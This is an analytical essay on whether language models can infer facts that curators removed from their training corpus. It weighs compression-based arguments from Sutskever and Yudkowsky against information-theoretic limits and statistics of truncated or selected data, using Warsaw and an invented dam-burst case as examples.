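# Does the real world leak into any large text corpus, however it is curated?

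## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Its corpus is all the text they train it on, and curation is deciding what the corpus contains. Developers curate for routine reasons, such as removing spam, and for more serious ones, such as keeping a model from learning how to make a pathogen. A censor could also curate a corpus to hide an event. Curators have less power over what a model learns if it can infer what they left out from the rest of the corpus.

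Suppose somebody deletes from a corpus every statement that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and trains a model on the rest. Given the words "The capital of Poland is", would the model rank Warsaw above Kraków and Gdańsk? Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Under the Influence* to illustrate how to set up such a test. They split a corpus into the text that carries a fact and a base without it, train one model on the whole corpus and another on the base alone, and compare the probabilities the two models give to right and wrong answers.

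The base would still contain a lot about Warsaw. Ambassadors take up their posts there, the Polish parliament sits there, and foreign newspapers write "Warsaw" when they mean the Polish government. Sentences like these do not state that Warsaw is the capital, but people would have written them less often if the capital were somewhere else. A trace is a statistical dependence between the remaining text and a fact that the text does not state.

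### Prediction as compression

The argument that models can exploit traces starts from how developers train them. A model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words (both called "words" here). At each position, it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training repeatedly adjusts the network across the corpus to raise the probability of the word that did come next. This lowers the loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next word.

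That quantity also measures length. In 1951 Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and wrote down a dash for each right guess and the correct letter for each wrong one. The person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. The resulting line of dashes and letters preserves the whole passage, because an exact twin of the guesser, given only that line, would make the same guesses and so could restore the original. Better guessing leaves fewer letters to send. From experiments like this, Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries roughly one bit (one binary digit) per letter, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely at every point.

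A technique named arithmetic coding does the same with probabilities in place of guesses. Start with the stretch of numbers from 0 to 1. For each word of the text, cut the current stretch into pieces, one for every possible next word, each as wide as its probability, and keep the piece that belongs to the actual word. Any number inside the final piece then identifies the whole text. The calculation, as *Ranking LLMs by compression* (2024) lays it out, takes two lines:

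$$\text{width of the final piece} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

$$\text{bits needed to name it} \approx -\log_2(\text{width}) = -\log_2 p_1 - \log_2 p_2 - \dots - \log_2 p_n$$

The second line holds because $k$ binary digits divide the interval from 0 to 1 into $2^k$ equal parts, so each extra digit halves their width. A word with probability $p$ therefore takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. If a model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9, the word takes about 0.15 bits; if the model spreads its probability evenly over a thousand towns, the word takes about 10. The sum over the whole text is its code length under that model. This is the same as the training loss, apart from the base of the logarithm and a division by the number of words. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that training a language model in the usual way already trains it to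 compress.

But the recipient needs a copy of the model to decode the message. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.9% of their original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip, an ordinary file compressor. When they counted the model as part of the message, the Llama 2 figure rose to 1,409%. As *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) explains, the total should include both the bits that describe the model and the bits that encode the text using the model.

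### Omission, slanted selection and fabrication

Curators can shape a corpus in three ways, and the argument fares differently against each.

Omission removes the passages that state a fact or treat a topic, which is harder than it sounds. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which aimed to produce a model without knowledge useful for biological weapons, first checked its corpus against a list of suspect terms. It took no further action on documents with two or fewer of those terms, which made up 91.58% of the documents in the main training set. This kind of screen takes little compute, but it can miss some relevant passages. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) aimed to replace the name of every person, place and organisation with a placeholder, but a hand check of 50 documents suggested that the software had missed 10 to 13% of the mentions. Residual text means passages that state an omitted fact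 outright and survive the filter. Even short ones may matter, since *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports results suggesting that models learn effectively from brief runs of words inside longer documents.

Experiments do not always distinguish residual text from traces. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text from which they had removed chosen facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. They then asked it to pick the right answer from five. To exclude knowledge carried over from English, they looked at the facts that the model got wrong in English. When the Persian text was complete, the model chose correctly in Persian for 32.1% of these facts. When the researchers deleted every Persian sentence that named both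 the subject and the answer, it still chose correctly for 30.1%. The score fell to 24.4% only when they deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject, and that was about the same as the score of a model with no Persian training (24.1%).

Oji and colleagues suspect that the model picked up the link from neighbouring sentences. Those sentences could be residual text, such as "He died in Princeton" straight after a sentence about Einstein, or a trace, such as an account of his last years at a Princeton institute. The scores look the same in either case.

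Slanted selection means including only true documents, but in misleading proportions. Suppose the curators fill the corpus with chronicles from the centuries when Polish kings held court in Kraków, and include very little written since. Every sentence would be accurate for its date, but a model that went by frequency would lean towards Kraków as Poland's capital.

Fabrication adds or rewrites text so that it states what is false, and how consistent the false statements are with one another makes a large difference. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, altered Wikipedia paragraphs in two ways. One replaced each name with a random name of the same type, so that France might become Brazil in one place and Norway in another. The other applied a single mapping throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Random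 replacement breaks the patterns of which names occur together, while the single mapping largely keeps them. The single mapping is an example of a coherent falsehood, a false system whose statements agree with one another and follow a rule. Developers can also fabricate after the main training by synthetic document finetuning, which means training the finished model further on many generated documents that all presuppose a chosen claim.

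### The argument in steps

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, have both argued that predicting text well means modelling whatever produced it. Applied to curation and laid out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. People produce text, and they all live in one world.
2. Facts in that world bear on one another. A capital has ministries, embassies and a parliament, and each of these has staff, visitors and history.
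3. Deleting the statement of a fact leaves behind the text about everything the fact bears on.
4. A compressor that exploits these connections can write the remaining text in fewer bits, so a good compressor will exploit them.
5. A good predictor is a good compressor.
6. So a model that predicts the remaining text well enough recovers the omitted fact.

The fifth step is the coding calculation above, which there is no need to dispute. It holds for poor predictors as well as good ones, but it doesn't explain what makes a predictor good. Shannon attributed his guessers' skill to their familiarity with words, idioms, clichés and grammar. A predictor can use these alone to shorten its code considerably before it needs any knowledge of geography.

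The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, and the two-part total shows what that step requires. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fact about Warsaw takes 20 bits to write into the model. The sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" no longer occurs anywhere in the corpus, so including the fact shortens the total only if it saves more than 20 bits by making other sentences slightly easier to predict. If it saves half a bit in each of 200 sentences about Polish politics, it saves 100 bits, and the shortest total description includes it. If only ten such sentences remain, it saves 5 bits, and the shortest total description leaves it out. A good compressor therefore recovers an omitted fact when the corpus contains enough traces of it to save more bits than the fact takes to write, which is a weaker claim than the fourth step appears to make.

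Training also matches this accounting only loosely. Developers fix the number of parameters beforehand and then minimise only the second part of the total, the bits for the text. Krestnikov built two experiments to detect compression as the mechanism behind a model's preference for correct answers, but found that both had measured something else. He keeps compression as a motivation for his work and doesn't claim to have shown that it operates.

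### From a trace to a model that uses the fact

People who make this argument, and people who attack it, tend to slide between three conclusions of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that the corpus carries a trace of a fact $F$, meaning that the remaining text $T$ has a different probability if $F$ is true than if it is false: $P(T \mid F) \neq P(T \mid \text{not } F)$. This condition concerns only the text and the world, and doesn't involve a learner. It is easy to meet, because almost any difference in probability, however small, satisfies it.

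A stronger conclusion is that the fact is recoverable, meaning that an ideal learner could infer it from the corpus. A standard version of such a learner is the Solomonoff predictor, which Delétang and colleagues describe. It averages the predictions of every program in a given programming language, and a program of $\ell$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs count for more. Suppose two of those programs differ only in that one contains the fact, which makes it $k$ bits longer but lets it encode the corpus in $s$ fewer bits. After the predictor has processed the corpus, the odds are $2^{s-k}$ to one in favour of the program with the fact. With the invented figures above, that is $2^{80}$ to one for 200 sentences and about one to 33,000 for ten. No computer can run this predictor, but it sets an upper limit, because no real model could infer something the predictor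 could not, except by luck or a helpful built-in bias.

The strongest conclusion, and the only one that would worry a censor, is that an actual trained model recovers the fact and can use it. A fact can be recoverable in principle but not in practice. If the corpus contained a few pages in a strong cipher whose plain text named the capital, an ideal learner could find the key, because the key would let it compress those pages further, but nobody expects ordinary training to find it. Real models fail at much easier things. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on 5.6 billion tokens and tested it on 7,731 facts, with about thirty possible answers each on average. It picked the right answer 3.6% of the time, roughly what guessing would give, mainly because few of the facts appeared often enough in its corpus. When a model of that size cannot name the capital of Poland, its failure is weak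 evidence that the corpus carried no trace of the answer.

A model can also answer correctly without knowing the fact being tested. If it always named the city that appeared most often in its training text for each country, it would get Poland's capital right, because Warsaw is also Poland's largest city, but it would get Australia's and Turkey's wrong. Oji and colleagues guarded against this by offering wrong answers close to the right one, including a country's largest city when that city is not the capital. Their model trained with the complete Persian text scored 61.6% in Persian when the wrong answers were drawn at random and 46.6% when they were close to the right one.

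The strongest conclusion requires out-of-context inference. A model does this when it works out during training a fact that no single document states, and later uses that fact without seeing those documents. For example, *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained a model further on only the distances from an unnamed "City 50337" to well-known cities, then asked it what people eat there. To answer, the model had to have worked out during training that the city was Paris, and then to connect that with what it had learned about France from other text.

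### Models, readers and three positions

Human readers of a curated library have sources of knowledge outside it, which a text-only model lacks. If the library holds nothing about the capital of Poland, a reader can visit Warsaw or ask a Pole. A reader who has learned about censorship elsewhere may also notice the gap and guess the reason. Even a reader who never checks anything knows distance, hunger and weather from experience that no librarian selected. Anything a text-only model could use to suspect its curators, including the idea that curators exist, reached it through them. The model does have one advantage, since its training covers the whole library, and a dependence too faint for any reader to notice may add up over a hundred thousand documents. A model that also learns from photographs, or that can search the web, has a second source, so the argument applies less to it.

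There are three main positions on the argument. The recovery position is that the argument is largely right, because text is so densely tied to the world that curators who delete statements remove much less than they think, and better predictors will recover more of what was deleted. The corpus-bound position is that a model learns only what its corpus carries, so skill at prediction cannot make up for traces that are thin or that fit several different facts equally well. The coherent-fabrication position is compatible with everything the recovery position holds about omission, but it concerns curators who write as well as delete. If they made their false corpus consistent enough, the shortest description of the text would be a description of the false world, and a perfect predictor would learn that world. Krestnikov's phrase "models compress text, not reality" fits this worry.

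## The case that prediction recovers what curators leave out

Much of the support for the recovery position comes from a claim that Sutskever made repeatedly in 2022 and 2023. In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that a model trained to predict human text might match people but never surpass them. Sutskever disagreed. He said that to predict the next token well, you have to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". People's thoughts, feelings and ideas lead them to write what they do, and he believed that a model could deduce all of these from next-token prediction and then guess, "to a pretty decent degree", what somebody wiser than any real person would do.

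Sutskever had given an example the previous October, when Greenberg (2022), in *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, asked him how prediction relates to understanding. On the last page of a mystery novel, the detective is about to name the culprit. A model that gives the right name a high probability as the next word must have understood a good deal of the plot. Sutskever cautioned that understanding is a nebulous concept, whereas anyone can measure how well a model guesses words.

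Like a curator, the novel's author withholds a fact, but the author leaves traces of it over 300 pages so that an attentive reader has a chance of solving the crime. Curators want to prevent that kind of inference. The novel also shows that a single inference may improve prediction very little. If there are eight equally likely suspects, the name takes 3 bits, and a model that has narrowed them down to two needs only 1. At Shannon's rate of one bit per letter, a novel of 500,000 letters takes about 500,000 bits, so narrowing down the suspects saves 2 of them on the final name. Learning to follow plots is still useful because it helps a model predict many other sentences and thousands of other novels, while knowing the identity of one particular murderer helps with very little else.

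Sutskever put the claim most strongly in a public conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA. According to the transcript in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he said that to compress data really well "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) also quotes him saying that a network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". He told Huang that this representation becomes more accurate as predictions improve.

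He could also point to an experiment in which researchers at OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a single neuron in it that corresponded to the sentiment of the review. This is good evidence that a predictor can pick out a cause that nobody labelled. It is weaker evidence that a predictor can pick out hidden facts with faint effects, because whether a customer liked the product influences almost every sentence of a review.

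### Compressing two files together

In August 2023 Sutskever gave a lecture with a more exact version of the idea, which *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* transcribes. Take two files, $X$ and $Y$, and a very good compressor. Compress each file separately, then join them and compress the result. Writing $C$ for the compressed length, the joined file should take no more room than the two separate ones, and any saving comes from patterns that the files share:

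$$\text{shared structure} = C(X) + C(Y) - C(X \text{ joined to } Y)$$

To apply this to curation, let $X$ be the text curators keep and $Y$ the text they delete. The shared structure is then how many fewer bits someone would need to reconstruct the deleted text if they had the kept text.

Prediction can recover a surprising amount of what curators leave out. One of Sutskever's examples starts with a pile of text in each of two languages and no translations between them. Suppose you look for a rule that turns the first pile into text with the same statistical patterns as the second. Few rules will work because so many patterns have to match, and he thought you might recover the true correspondence between the languages almost completely. On this reasoning, an ideal learner could still translate even if curators deleted every bilingual dictionary and every translated book.

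Sutskever also said in the lecture that the extra data might hold the answer to your problem or might be totally useless, and that you may not know which. His result is that a good enough compressor will have used whatever help was there. An ideal learner would therefore miss no traces in a curated corpus, but we can't infer from this how many traces the curators left.

### From prediction to entangled facts

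Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the general claim on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* gives the example of an interview transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence before answering. To predict a new answer accurately, a model has to predict the silent thinking, which means working out how the professor understood the question and what he knows about physics. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a model that could do this would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor, and that memorising text wouldn't be enough, because the text reflects a "complicated and messy world".

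These passages from Sutskever and from Yudkowsky and Soares are about text in general and don't discuss curation. Extending their claims to text curated to hide something requires a further premise, that facts are connected too widely for a curator to remove all their effects.

Yudkowsky had argued for something close to that premise in 2008, in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, which is about lying. A man who invents a business trip also has to invent a reason for it, so he says he was negotiating with an important client. His questioner is delighted at the promotion this implies and offers to ring his boss to thank him, so the man now has to lie about whether the boss is in. Each false statement contradicts some neighbouring fact, which the liar must then falsify too. Yudkowsky thinks people "often fail to imagine all the facts they would need to distort". He imagines someone handing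 a geologist a pebble and claiming it came from the beach at Half Moon Bay in California. The geologist might know at once that this was false, perhaps because it was the wrong kind of rock, and the liar wouldn't have known there was anything to check.

Yudkowsky's claim in the essay is narrower than its title suggests. He thinks a single pebble carries the laws of physics, but he doubts that it determines Earth's countries and politics, since other planets could produce the same pebble. He also notes that a penny on Earth pulls on the Moon, but too weakly for anyone to tell from studying the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails. So although general laws leave traces everywhere, a particular event may leave traces that no learner could separate from noise.

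The essay is awkward support for the recovery position for two reasons. Yudkowsky considers silence safer than lying, because a person who keeps quiet has no false story to maintain, and omission is a kind of silence. Also, the questioner exposes the business-trip story by making a phone call, whereas a text-only model can catch only contradictions within the corpus.

### When a hidden fact pays for itself

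The calculation for Warsaw in the previous section can be used to estimate how many traces are enough to recover any fact, and an invented event makes the quantities easier to picture. Suppose that a dam burst above a small town one spring night and killed 300 people, and that censors deleted every report of it. They kept the parish burial register, the contracts for three new bridges, a revision of the national building code and the memoirs of a man who grew up with his aunt. Each of these is a little easier to predict for a reader who knows that the dam burst.

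Let $K$ be the number of bits needed to write the fact into the model, $N$ the number of remaining documents it bears on, and $d$ the average number of bits it saves in each of them. The average includes any documents that the fact makes harder to predict. If the shortest total description without the fact takes $L$ bits, then

$$\text{total with the fact} = L + K - N d$$

which is less than $L$ when

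$$N d > K.$$

Suppose $K = 200$ bits, which at Shannon's rate is about 200 letters of English, enough to say where the dam was, when it burst and what happened. Suppose also that $d = 0.5$ bits, so the fact makes the wording of a typical affected document about 1.4 times as probable ($2^{0.5}$). With 400 affected documents, the fact saves as many bits as it takes to state, and with more than 400, including it shortens the total description. With only 100, it saves 50 bits but takes 200 to state, so the shortest description leaves it out.

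The threshold is fairly sharp. The Solomonoff predictor's odds in favour of the dam are $2^{Nd-K}$ to one. They are about a thousand to one against at 380 documents, even at 400, and about a thousand to one in favour at 420.

The claim that a "sufficiently large" corpus will reveal a hidden fact is a claim about $N$. If one document in a million bears on the dam, the corpus needs 400 million documents to reach the threshold. $K$ doesn't grow with the corpus, so if the proportion of affected documents holds steady, any fact with a positive $d$ eventually reaches the threshold. This is the part of the arithmetic that most favours the recovery position.

 

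But a corpus can be large enough for one fact and far too small for another. A billion extra documents of computer code would not increase $N$ for the dam. People also wrote a limited number of documents about that valley, and once the corpus contains them all, $N$ cannot rise.

The inequality also compares the full fact with nothing at all, and a compressor has other options. It could store a cheaper and vaguer statement, such as "many people in the town died that week". Suppose this takes 60 bits and saves 0.4 bits per document, because most of what the dam explains in these documents comes down to the deaths. The net savings in bits would be:

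| Affected documents | "Many people died that week" | The full fact about the dam |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −20 | −150 |
| 400 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 340 | 300 |
| 2,000 | 740 | 800 |

The vague statement starts to save space at 150 documents, and the full fact saves more only from 1,400. Between those two sizes, the best compressor would encode that something terrible had happened in the town but not that a dam was responsible, so the censors would have succeeded if their aim was to protect the engineers who built it.

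### How curators can fight back

Curators can change each term of the inequality. With 1,000 affected documents, the fact about the dam saves 500 bits, and they need to reduce that to below 200. They could lower $N$ by deleting a little over 600 of the documents. Or they could keep every document and lower $d$ to less than 0.2, for instance by removing the dates from the burial register and the town's name from the contracts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* lowers $d$ across a whole corpus by replacing names with placeholders. Curators could also raise $K$ by removing most of what the corpus contains about dams in general, since the model would then have to store what a dam is before it could store the fact that one had burst.

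All of this removes useful text too, and curators have to find the documents first. A search for the name of the dam won't turn up the memoirs of the man who lived with his aunt. Like the liars in Yudkowsky's remark, curators don't know all the connections, so they don't know what to remove.

Curators, however, only need to push the total saving below the number of bits needed to encode the fact, so they can leave some traces in place. Some traces also save far more bits than others. If 100 of the 1,000 documents account for 350 of the 500 bits, deleting those 100 leaves a saving of 150 bits, which is too little. The strongest traces are probably also the easiest to find, since a document that depends heavily on the dam is likely to mention water, engineers or the date. The target is therefore realistic, at least when the fact is narrow and curators are willing to delete more related documents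 than strictly necessary.

### Whether ordinary knowledge implies the rest

A bolder version of the recovery position holds that ordinary knowledge already implies what the curators removed, so a model doesn't need particular traces of it. In an internet forum discussion about filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, one participant imagined a perfect filter that would make a model fail completely on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for making weapons, but lose nothing on MMLU, a broad exam in academic and professional subjects. Another commenter doubted that this was strictly possible, because MMLU knowledge, "fit well enough, requires inventing the universe". The commenter argued that humans had worked out the dangerous technologies themselves, so a sufficiently intelligent model could in principle do the same. Someone replied only that they suspected "fit well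 enough" doesn't "track anything in reality".

The sceptic is right if the phrase refers to exam answers. The correct choice among four options carries at most 2 bits of information, so the answers to 16,000 such questions carry at most 32,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes. A compressor would not store a detailed account of the world to save so little. *Deep Ignorance* also reports a practical counterexample, in which filtered models scored near chance on the biology part of WMDP without notable losses in unrelated knowledge.

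A better reading requires the model to fit all the text from which somebody could learn those subjects. An ideal compressor with unlimited computing time needs no extra bits for a fact that follows logically from what it already stores, so $K$ is close to zero. "Well enough" then refers to a real limit. But nobody can tell how close a trained model is to that limit, so a defender can explain away any failure to recover a fact by saying that the fit wasn't good enough yet. The appeal to human inventors is also weaker than it looks, because inventors ran experiments and a text-only model can't. The commenter conceded much of this, allowing that a clean separation "may be effectively possible" and that reasoning its way to a pattern it entirely lacks may be disproportionately hard for a model.

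### Ideal compressors and trained networks

The inequality describes a compressor that finds the shortest description, however much computation that takes. In his 2023 lecture, Sutskever called a trained network a miniature version of such a compressor, because training searches only over programs that fit in limited memory and run for a limited number of steps. A real network therefore falls short of the ideal in its size, its data and how it searches.

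How much text a fact must save to be worth storing depends on the network's size. A network with spare room can store facts that save fewer bits than they occupy, so the 400-document threshold may be too strict. In a full network, a new fact has to displace something else. Suppose the least useful material in the network saves 5 bits of text for every bit of storage it occupies. The fact about the dam occupies 200 bits, so it would have to save more than 1,000 bits of text to displace that material, and that would take 2,000 documents rather than 400.

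Faint traces are hard to learn from limited data, even where enough of them exist. A document of 1,000 words takes roughly 5,000 bits at Shannon's rate, and the dam accounts for half a bit of that. Training adjusts the network after each small batch of documents, and in almost every batch the rest of the text influences the adjustment far more than that half-bit does. The network has to accumulate all 400 half-bits over many noisy steps, whereas an ideal learner would add them up exactly.

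The most serious limit may be how training searches for ideas. Training lowers the loss in small steps, so nothing guides it towards an idea that improves prediction only once it is complete. In the dialogue *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a participant named Kaarel argues that this method probably couldn't invent most mathematical concepts "at any scale that fits in this universe", even though they are useful for prediction. He says people invent such concepts by thinking about what concept they need, not by making small improvements. This is his opinion, and the limit can't be absolute, because the model that identified "City 50337" as Paris did combine hints from separate documents. But that model's further training consisted entirely of distances that all pointed to a single city.

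A model may also predict well without the kind of knowledge that would expose a hidden fact. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Keyon Vafa compares Kepler with Newton. Both had models that worked very well on one task, but only Newton's ideas carried over to new tasks. Similarly, a network could predict the burial register from patterns in other registers but be unable to explain why the town needed three new bridges.

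Sutskever has become more cautious about what training on text achieves. In his second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he still described the training data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". But he also said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and wondered whether a model's mistakes might come from places where the data happened to give it too little support. If accidental gaps can cause mistakes, gaps that curators create deliberately should be able to as well.

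## The case that a model can learn only what its corpus carries

People who hold the corpus-bound position can accept the calculation about the dam. If the fact saves no bits in any document, no number of documents makes it worth storing. A more general result applies to every possible learner, whether or not it works by compression.

### The information limit

Let $F$ be a fact and $T$ the curated text. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a learner should place on the fact after reading:

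$$\frac{P(F \mid T)}{P(\text{not } F \mid T)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(T \mid F)}{P(T \mid \text{not } F)}$$

If the text is statistically independent of the fact, the text is equally probable whether the fact is true or false. The last fraction is then 1, and reading the text doesn't change the odds. The learner may still guess correctly, but only because of the odds it started with.

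Information theorists call the general version the data processing inequality. Write $I(F;T)$ for the average number of bits by which the text reduces uncertainty about the fact, and let $M$ be a model trained on that text alone. Then

$$I(F;M) \leq I(F;T).$$

Adding parameters, training for longer and letting the model reason at length are ways of processing $T$, so none can raise the right-hand side. Strict independence is rare, but the inequality also limits how much a learner can gain from faint traces. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and the text carries 0.1 bits of information about which is right. On such questions, no learner can average better than about 68% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

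What a model can learn depends on the whole corpus, so curators can't establish that a corpus is independent of a fact by checking documents one at a time. Suppose a minister and a general were each in Gdańsk or Kraków on a certain night, with all four combinations equally likely. One letter mentions that they were in the same city, and another that the general was in Gdańsk. Neither letter alone makes the minister's location any less uncertain, but together they imply that the minister was in Gdańsk.

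In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object that this kind of accounting misses something important. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of the games and the learning algorithm take few bits to write down, so by the usual measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing, yet it plays better than any person. The paper proposes a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

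Their objection is good, but it doesn't apply to the dam. The rules of chess already determine which moves are strong, so AlphaZero needed computation rather than evidence. It could have played itself forever without finding out who won a particular village tournament. Similarly, a model can work out consequences of its corpus that no writer noticed, but not an event that the corpus leaves completely open. More computation brings a real model closer to the information limit but can't take it past that limit.

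### What an ideal predictor converges on

A theorem about the Solomonoff predictor seems to favour the recovery position. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that if the data come from a process a computer could simulate, the predictor's probabilities converge on that process's probabilities.

The proof of a closely related result is short. The predictor is a weighted average, so if the true process has a weight of $w$, the average must give any text at least $w$ times the probability that the true process gives it. Taking logarithms turns this into a statement about code length:

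$$\text{bits under the average} \leq \text{bits under the true process} + \log_2 \frac{1}{w}$$

If $w$ is $2^{-1000}$, the predictor's total loss over the corpus is at most 1,000 bits more than the true process's, whether the corpus has a million words or a trillion. The predictor can't keep making noticeably worse predictions than the true process, because its extra loss would soon pass that limit.

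*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes Solomonoff's result as convergence to the true environment. In the theorem, the environment is whatever generates the learner's data. For a text-only model, that is the world together with the writers who chose what to record and the curator who chose what to keep. The theorem therefore guarantees good predictions of the curated text but does not guarantee true beliefs about the world.

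Two different worlds can produce the same text. In one, a dam burst and a curator removed every document the burst had affected. In the other, the dam held and there was no curator. If each possible corpus is as probable in one world as in the other, the actual corpus never shifts the odds between them. A predictor can keep dividing its weight between the two worlds and still predict the text perfectly. How it divides that weight depends on which world has the shorter program, and therefore partly on the programming language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the choice of language changes the bound on prediction errors only by a constant. The choice is therefore unimportant for prediction, but it affects how much probability the predictor gives to the dam having burst.

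A model that converges on its corpus also imitates the corpus's omissions. Finzi and colleagues observe that the process that generated the data is a perfect model of itself, and no other model can achieve a higher expected likelihood. In the Warsaw example, an ideal predictor given "The capital of Poland is" would continue with something the corpus does contain, such as "lovely in spring", and would give "Warsaw" almost no probability, even if it had inferred both that Warsaw is the capital and the curator's rule. A researcher who looked only at the probability of "Warsaw" would wrongly conclude that the predictor didn't know the capital. A better test would be to ask where a new ambassador to Poland will live.

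Real models lack even the guarantee about prediction. Sterkenburg sets out an argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that for any predictor a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence of ones and zeros that the predictor will never learn. Each digit in the sequence is one to which the predictor, given the earlier digits, assigns a probability of at most one half. So no trained network is universal in the way that Solomonoff's predictor is.

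### When a reader can undo the selection

Selection often hides less than it appears to, provided that the reader knows something about how it worked. Suppose the yearly harvests in a country's districts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Officials publish only the harvests above 100. The published figures then average

$$100 + 15\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 112,$$

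with a standard deviation of about 9.

With enough reports, a reader who knows the reporting rule and the bell shape can recover the true mean of 100, although every figure she has seen is higher. For any candidate mean and standard deviation, she can calculate what the figures above 100 would look like and compare them with the published ones. A bell curve with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 19 would also give an average of 112 above the cut-off, but those figures would have a standard deviation of about 9.8 instead of 9. Only the true mean and standard deviation match both the average and the standard deviation of the published figures.

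A reader who knows neither the rule nor the shape can't work out the true average. A second country could have harvests that never fall below 100 and follow just the right-hand half of that bell curve, with officials who publish everything. Both countries would publish the same figures with the same probabilities, so she couldn't tell from the reports which country she was reading about, even though the true average is 100 in the first and 112 in the second.

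Statisticians have worked on this problem for more than a century. *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* (Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2018) describes how Francis Galton analysed the speeds of American trotting horses in 1897. The register listed only horses that had trotted a mile in two and a half minutes or less, and nobody had counted the slower ones. Because Galton knew the cutoff and assumed that the speeds followed a bell curve, he could estimate the mean for all the horses.

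Daskalakis and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the full bell curve as accurately as it likes if it can find out, for any value, whether that value would have appeared in the data. The number of samples it needs grows with the desired accuracy at about the same rate as if nothing were missing. They also prove that if the rule deciding which values are missing could be anything, even infinitely many samples aren't enough for a rough estimate. When half the values are missing, as in the harvest example, no method can guarantee to get the probability of every event right to within 25 percentage points. This is because such a rule can remove values from two different bell curves so that what remains of each looks the same.

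In a middle case, the reader doesn't know the rule but knows that it is simple. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2024), in *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians*, give an efficient method for a bell curve with a single unknown cut-off. In the harvest example, the published figures are most common just above 100, and none are below it. A reader who expects a bell curve with one cut-off can see that the officials set it at 100.

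A reader who knows the rule for leaving out data also needs to know how the missing data were distributed. Knowing that officials suppress figures below 100 doesn't tell a reader how many such figures there were or how low they went. Economists have the same problem when they study women's labour supply, because they observe wages only for women who have jobs. In one standard model, according to *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019), researchers can't correct for this selection without stronger assumptions about the mathematical form of the relationships.

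A text-only model can learn the rule and the shape of the harvest distribution only from its corpus. It could learn that harvests follow a bell curve from a neighbouring country's complete figures, and find the rule in an official's memoirs. If curators cut every country's figures at 100 and delete the memoirs, the model has no source for either.

### Relationships that survive selection

Selected data may preserve some relationships even when the overall average can't be recovered. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, work out exactly when selected data allow a reader to recover a conditional probability, such as the chance of a good harvest given a wet year. They draw a diagram of causes, with an extra node for whether a case gets into the data. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural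 Events* (2022) summarises the simplest situation, which has two variables, $X$ and $Y$. The probability of $Y$ given $X$ is recoverable if selection depends only on $X$, but not if selection depends on $Y$.

A hypothetical set of 200 reports shows why. Half are from wet years and half from dry years, and censors delete some reports at random from a chosen group.

| Reports available | Good harvests in wet years | Good harvests in dry years |
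|---|---|---|
| All of them | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Half the dry-year reports deleted | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Half the bad-harvest reports deleted | 80 of 90 (89%) | 40 of 70 (57%) |

Deleting reports by weather leaves both percentages unchanged, but it raises the overall share of good harvests from 60% to 67%. A reader with uncensored weather records can correct this. She learns from them that half the years were dry, so she averages 80% and 40% and gets 60%. Bareinboim and colleagues also give conditions for this kind of correction, which uses unbiased data on some of the variables.

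Deleting reports by outcome changes both percentages but preserves the ratio between the odds. Before the deletion, the odds of a good harvest are 4 to 1 in wet years and 2 to 3 in dry ones. Afterwards, they are 8 to 1 and 4 to 3. Both times, the odds are six times as high in wet years as in dry ones. A reader who knew that the censors chose which reports to delete only by the harvest could recover this ratio without knowing how many they had deleted.

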